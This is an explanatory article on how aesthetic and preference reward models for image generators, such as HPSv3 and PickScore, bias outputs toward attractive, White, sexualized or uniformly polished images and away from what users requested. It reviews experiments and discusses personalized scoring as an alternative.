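BLIP is a network that judges how well an image and a text match. Its results show that even a small network could interpret the prompts. HPSv3, the newest preference score in the table, did worse than guessing in every test. Guo and colleagues note that unconventional tastes would have shown up in the divisive pairs that HPSv3's developers left out of the training data. PickScore may have done better because it learned from the choices of people who had written the prompts themselves and so had a reason to care whether the images matched them.

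Generators trained on such scores can also become bad at drawing unhappy people. Guo and colleagues used 30 neutral scenes and changed only the emotion named in the prompt. They used BLIP to score the faces for the requested emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, while the original Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both.

### Photographs and paintings

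The same preference appears when the unattractive image is a photographer's deliberate work. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with features such as motion blur, film grain or extreme exposure, and used a generator to make a clean version of each scene. The prompts asked for the unusual style, but HPSv3 scored the clean versions 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap reached 13.2 points for pictures that imitate worn or damaged film. A general advantage for AI-generated images could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained large with generators whose pictures look less polished.

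Famous paintings do poorly too. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while AI-generated images considered highly aesthetic score 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS collection averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve in HPSv3's August 2025 ranking of image generators.

This ranking is weaker evidence than the test with photographs. Preference models learn from comparisons between images for the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not be comparable. A language model wrote the captions for the paintings, while the generators in the ranking worked from a different set of prompts. A fairer test would compare each painting with images generated from the same caption and ask people which they prefer.

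### What happens to faces

A request for a plain face can fail in the same way. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a test of ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its random starting noise by following the gradient of a reward. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α, estimated by another network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The reward is supposed to reflect how well an image matches its prompt, but it increased as the images moved away from the prompt.

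The preference models probably learned this from their raters. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. The effect was stronger when people ranked by aesthetic preference, but it persisted when they ranked by image quality.

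To see which facial features affect the scores, the researchers edited 40 features of 100 faces one at a time. Of these features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a fourth preference score, at 0.49 to 0.68. Its correlation with ImageReward was only 0.30. The LAION score showed no special link to attractiveness, so not every aesthetic score particularly favors attractive faces.

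Mannering and colleagues removed much of the bias by adjusting each score for the face's estimated attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09. But a generator trained on the adjusted score might still learn to beautify faces in ways the attractiveness estimate misses.

Optimization can also change who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues started with images of people at work whose apparent race they knew. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor," did not mention race. They then used ReNO to raise one score at a time. Afterward, they classified the people's apparent race again by comparing each image with portraits of people who had stated their own race. As a baseline, they optimized for fine detail alone, which has nothing to do with people.

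| Score raised | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93% | 86% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 80% | 64% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% |
| LAION score | 16% | 6% | 38% |
| Fine detail only | 15% | 10% | 33% |

The baseline matters because almost any change to the noise may bring back the generators' usual subject. They rarely draw an Asian doctor, for example, unless the prompt asks for one. Averaged over the three groups, optimizing for PickScore or the LAION score turned roughly 20 percent of the people White, about as many as the baseline did. Optimizing for HPS turned 89 percent White. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the HPS score instead of raising it, only 24 percent of the Black subjects became White, so the direction of the optimization clearly made a difference.

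HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest in sets of similar portraits, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest." An association between White faces and praise therefore cannot fully explain the rankings.

PickScore had a different fault. Raising it increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though the prompts in this test named only the person's race and sex and an everyday activity, such as holding a cellphone. The optimized pictures included undressing, sexualized poses and nudity. The effect may partly reflect what users of the Pick-a-Pic website asked for and liked.

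Neither ReNO experiment retrained a generator, but Mannering and colleagues separately retrained two, one with HPSv2.1 and the other with PickScore. The faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the ImageReward score of pictures of people at work, more than 39 percent of the women became men. The direction of the gender shift therefore depends on both the reward and the subject.

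### Whether generated images share one look

Users often complain of an "AI look." *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes it as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. That year Krea, which makes image-generation software, and Black Forest Labs (BFL), which develops the FLUX models, released a generator meant to avoid it. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea* announcement calls the look oversaturated but doesn't explain it.

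*The Rise of Opinionated Models* quotes Krea's report, which gives two causes related to aesthetic scores. Developers often choose training images by the LAION score, which Krea found to favor bright pictures, pictures of women, blurry backgrounds and soft textures. They also train on the combined preferences of people with different tastes. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea found that public preference datasets encouraged symmetry, soft textures and bland composition.

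*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes two more causes. The first is AI-generated pictures in the training data. According to the report, even a small share of them biases what a model draws, so Krea's engineers removed them from the first stage of training. The second is the program that expands a user's short prompt into a detailed one. When the engineers trained it on image rewards, it tended to settle on one safe "house style." They added a reward for variety to counter this, but variety collapsed whenever that reward was too small.

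These observations come from engineers who build such systems, but Krea also sells its models as an alternative to the AI look, and it did not test each cause separately. Guo and colleagues' experiment gives some independent support to Krea's 2025 model, whose HPSv3 score fell by 4.4 points on unattractive prompts, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev. But Krea started from a rawer version of FLUX, which may explain the difference just as well as its choice of training data does.

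An experiment in the journal *Patterns* found that generated images can converge on a few motifs without any reward. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, which describes images. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. One starting prompt, which PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) quotes, was about finding an old book in a forgotten language. After 100 rounds, all 700 runs had arrived at one of about 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which the researchers called "visual elevator music."

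Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that more random settings, longer prompts and other pairs of models did not prevent this convergence. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes kept one motif for hundreds of rounds and then suddenly switched to another. Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training images, which have in common the things people like to photograph. Each description also loses details of the picture, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is typical.

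The loop therefore provides little evidence about aesthetic rewards, although aesthetic filters may have influenced which images the generator was trained on. It also differs from ordinary use, in which a person writes a prompt and looks at the first result. Running the same loop with one generator before and after reward training would show whether the reward speeds up convergence or reduces the number of motifs.

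Some writers on visual culture also point to the training images. *Why does AI art look like that* (2025) gives the example of a generated armadillo in a desert. Most armadillos live in South and Central America, often in jungle, but artists usually draw them in deserts. In *Platform Realism*, Meyer likewise argues that generated images are inherently generic.

The clearest evidence against rewards comes from comparing a generator before and after it is trained on a reward, as with DanceFlux and the retrained face models. These comparisons show that rewards can make pictures prettier but less faithful to the user's request. They do not show how much of the AI look in commercial generators comes from rewards, because those generators also use similar training images, filters and prompt-rewriting methods.

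### One default or many

A common style can still be a sensible default. Krea gives the example of one user who loves fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. Suppose each would rate their favorite style 9, the other's favorite 3, and a polished compromise 6.5. A developer who doesn't know which user is asking does best with the compromise, because either favorite would average only 6. Most people who type a short prompt say nothing about style, and votes on Arena suggest that training on common preferences can make a strong generator somewhat more popular.

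Once the developer knows which user is asking, each user can get an image they would rate a 9. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general preferences by default, but they object when it overrides an explicit request. They also worry that people whose requests keep failing will adapt their taste to the machine. Taylor and colleagues similarly criticize choosing training data with a one-size-fits-all measure of beauty.

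A personalized predictor learns about the user from their earlier ratings. A simple version adds a personal correction to a shared score:

score for user *u* = shared score + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where the *f*s are features of the image, such as how abstract it is, and the *w*s are weights fitted to that user's ratings. With choices instead of ratings, the same score goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

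The number of ratings needed to detect a preference depends on how strong and how consistent it is. Suppose someone rates abstract pictures one point higher than figurative ones on average, but their ratings within each kind vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After *n* ratings of each kind, the estimated difference has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/*n*). With 5 ratings of each kind, that is 0.95 points, almost as large as the preference. With 50 of each, it is 0.3. Several dozen ratings can reveal a broad preference like this one, but subtler preferences need more.

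Personal models help most where people disagree. In Brielmann, Berentelg and Dayan's dog experiment, they predicted ratings far better than the group's averages did. But they need data about the person, and the models tested on the LAPIS artworks were much less accurate for new raters. Some of that gap may come from not knowing how generously a new person rates, and knowing this wouldn't help in choosing a picture for them.

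The main practical difficulty with a personal score is new users, since few people will rate dozens of pictures before asking for one. The score can also go out of date, because how much people like a picture depends partly on what they have just seen. And if a user tends to prefer faces of one race, the score could favor those faces in every picture of a doctor.

Even a perfect model of a designer's taste would give the wrong score for the charity's poster, because the designer may love bright, cheerful pictures and still need a bleak one. The generator needs information about the task. Krea 2 lets users supply one or more reference images and set how strongly each should influence the style, so the designer could supply a bleak photograph without rating anything.
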